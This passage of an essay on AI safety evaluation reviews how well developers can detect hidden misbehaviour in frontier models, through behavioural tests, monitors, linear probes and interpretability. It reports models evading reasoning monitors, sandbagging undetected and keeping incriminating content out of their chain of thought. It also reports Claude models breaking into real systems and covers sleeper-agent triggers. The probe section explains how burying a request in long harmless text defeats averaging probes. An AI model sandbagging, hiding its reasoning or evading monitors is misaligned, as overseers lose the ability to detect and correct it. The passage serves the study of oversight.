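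Anthropic also measured how well Mythos 5 could conceal things. A model that tries to misbehave too rarely for testers to notice must control how often it does so. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the model had to work out its own method, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. It was also not very reliable at keeping a password secret through a long interrogation, though it did better than most of the other models.

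In another test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but did in 14.4% of trials when the monitor could see only its visible output. With a specially tuned prompt, it succeeded in 9.2% of trials even when the monitor could read its reasoning, so the near-zero result had understated what the model could do.

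GPT-6 Astra's results in September were more worrying. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. It also had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and put less incriminating information there.

In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not what it is inclined to do. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

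Even so, the adversarial results weaken the reassuring ones to the extent that those depend on reading the model's reasoning. A chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehaviour is less informative if the model can keep such signs out of it. OpenAI draws much the same lesson and calls for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of its three main approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

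### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report bases its "very unlikely" rating for unknown, pervasive misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and alignment tests. According to the report, each of these four kinds of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

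The stronger conclusion therefore depends on how independent the four arguments are. If a model could hide a bad aim well enough to pass the alignment tests, earlier models might have hidden one too, and both arguments would fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises.

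Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but they credited the models' limited capabilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that the August report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

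METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It assessed Anthropic's argument without running new tests on the models, so the review can't show that Anthropic missed a hidden aim. But METR's reason for thinking the risk is low becomes weaker as models improve. Anthropic would then need better evidence about what its models are inclined to do, but the auditing agent in AuditBench missed the best-hidden behaviours in more than three-quarters of its attempts.

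## Whether examining a model's internals avoids the problem

Some people conclude from the missed jailbreaks that developers need to understand how a model works inside, because a fact about the mechanism can cover inputs nobody has tried. Hubinger gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Someone who could read the model's mechanism might find the part that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, without knowing the factors.

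The missed jailbreaks show that testing a model from outside leaves gaps, but they don't show that anyone can work out how a model with many billions of weights operates by examining its internals. Similarly, a blood test that misses some cancers gives a doctor reason to want a better test, but doesn't show that one exists.

Understanding a model's internals wouldn't always be enough, either. Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about how dangerous Fable 5's answers to Amazon were, and a full account of how the model produced those answers wouldn't have settled the disagreement. A developer also has to use that understanding to fix the model, although knowing why UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked might have helped OpenAI block similar ones too.

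### A correlation, an explanation and a guarantee

Claims about a model's internals vary greatly in strength. The weakest is that some internal activity tends to accompany a behaviour. As a model reads and writes, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a model had only two activations, 0.5 and 2, and the probe's weights were 1 and 3, the score would be 6.5. If the developer had set the threshold at 5, the probe would flag the text.

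Developers train the probe's weights on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. A good score on new examples shows that the activity and the harm usually occur together, but not that the model uses that activity to produce the harmful answer.

Researchers claim more when they explain a circuit, a group of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, one model added security holes to its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To explain the circuit behind this, researchers would have to identify the parts that respond to "2024" and trace how they change the code. They could then test the explanation by switching those parts off, which should make the model write secure code even when the prompt gives the year as 2024, or by switching them on when the year is 2023, which should make it add the holes.

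A guarantee covers every possible input. For example, if part of a network computes 3a − 2b, and a and b always lie between 0 and 1, we can know without testing any values that the result will never exceed 3.

No developer has a guarantee like that against jailbreaks of a frontier model. Simple methods for calculating limits on a network's output get less precise as the network gets deeper. For example, if a is between 0 and 1 and a network computes a − a, the answer is always zero, but a method that treats the two copies of a separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Over dozens of layers, the range can become too wide to be useful. A guarantee would also require a mathematical definition of "dangerous help", and experts disagree about how to define it even in plain English.

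### Probes in service

The internal methods developers have deployed against jailbreaks are mostly probes and similar classifiers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, which include activation classifiers, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI doesn't report how much the activation classifiers contributed, and UK AISI still jailbroke the model in every round.

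A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations it reads. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs eight billion, about 20,000 times as many. On roughly 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, Anthropic's best probe let about 1.4% of attacks through, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

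In its public summary, Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. The saved exchanges are weak evidence for this, because nobody could adjust those attacks to get around the new probe. The bounty on the finished system is a better test, but its single high-risk jailbreak doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. If high-risk jailbreaks had occurred at the same rate as in the previous version, which had no probe, there would have been a 48% chance of seeing one or none. The finished system did clearly reduce computing, using about an eighth as much as the previous version.

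*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so an attacker can evade it by burying a request in harmless text. If 50 tokens of a 100-token prompt score 4 each and the others score −1, the average is 1.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. If the same 50 tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000, the average falls almost to −1, and the probe doesn't flag it.

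The table compares four of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as an ordinary model would. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
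| Probe that uses the highest scores anywhere | 8.35% | 0.0% | 3.94% | 43.97% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

A better probe design fixed most of the trouble with long prompts. Training on long prompts did too, but took 22 times the resources. The researchers could make both fixes because they knew that long prompts were a problem. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

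A probe has much the same weakness as behavioural testing, because its reliability is limited by the examples someone thought to collect. An attacker can get past it by finding an input where the correlation it relies on doesn't hold. Probes are therefore not a complete defence, which is why developers use them alongside other classifiers.

Nobody was relying on an explanation of the model's mechanisms when UK AISI broke GPT-5.6, so that failure didn't test one. If researchers knew which parts of a model produced a dangerous answer, a request disguised in a new way would still have to work through those parts, unless the model had another route to the answer that the researchers had missed.

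### How much researchers can explain

By 2023, many researchers had given up looking for mechanisms in a model's neurons, the individual units that each produce one number. Neurons are the obvious place to look, but Anthropic (2023) wrote that they were not a natural unit for human understanding because many responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

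Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that translate a model's activity into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. The translation loses a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one point in a model with the best available translation would usually leave the model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The lost information could include the mechanism a safety researcher most needs to find.

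Researchers have taken a renewed interest in neurons in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that circuits can be traced directly through neurons, using no more neurons than the number of autoencoder features that would be needed.

In October, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In Cammarata's account, neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have mostly spread from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

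Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A month later, work from Anthropic's fellows programme reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

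Even if 90% of a model's neurons each have one job, that doesn't mean 90% of its behaviour is explained, because a behaviour depends on how thousands of neurons combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to predict almost as well as they do with all of them. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to 286,000 in the largest. If 3% of those 286,000 were neurons that nobody understands, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, the largest model would use about 8,600 of them on every token.

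None of these researchers gives a figure for the share of a whole model's behaviour that people can explain. The closest they come is to test descriptions of single neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents describe neurons in a newer Qwen model and then checked the descriptions in several ways:

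- From the description alone, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron fires strongly.
- Using the descriptions, they wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

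These are serious tests, and a vague description would probably fail the last one. The 95% is less impressive, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also report that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts they studied raises the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Bushnaq had warned about measures like this in the earlier work on autoencoders, because the error might rise only slightly even when a method misses most of a model's features.

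Rare behaviour is the harder problem for safety. Goodfire describes a Colorado neuron with a second, rare role connected with tornadoes. Missing that role would hardly affect an average score, and a hidden aim could be just as rare and as easily missed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people originally wanted to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen.

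### Using each method to check the other

A more modest proposal combines the two kinds of search. Researchers would use what they find inside a model to decide what to test, then use the tests to check whether they had understood those findings correctly. This could help with the guessing that AuditBench's agents struggled with.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some support for examining a model's internals. They compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to see which ones the retraining had changed. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. A developer could do the same after each round of training, because it has the earlier version. The method would be less useful for finding an aim present in both versions.

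They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Judged by behaviour alone, the models' lower scores would look like success, but most of the forgetting methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so a red team has good reason to try to recover it. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a better explanation doesn't necessarily make a better safeguard.

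The most serious challenge to this combination comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant. Méloux and colleagues point out that the main methods for explaining AI models can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

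Behavioural tests may not catch such a mistake. If a false explanation leads a red team to suspect that a model wants to escape, the team may well find an example and take it as confirmation, because a determined search can get bad behaviour out of almost any model. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to report how uncertain they are. Here, a second team could run the same search starting from randomly chosen neurons. If it found as many examples, the explanation would not have helped the first team's search.

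Tigges and colleagues' tests partly answer the objection, because a false description of a neuron would be a poor guide to writing text that makes it fire. But those tests concern single neurons, and a claim about a model's aim would involve many neurons working together. Internal evidence is also less attractive when explanations have to be checked by testing, because the tests again cover only the inputs that someone tries. Researchers could correctly explain how a model responds to the year 2024, confirm the explanation with thousands of prompts, and still miss another trigger in a part of the model they hadn't examined.
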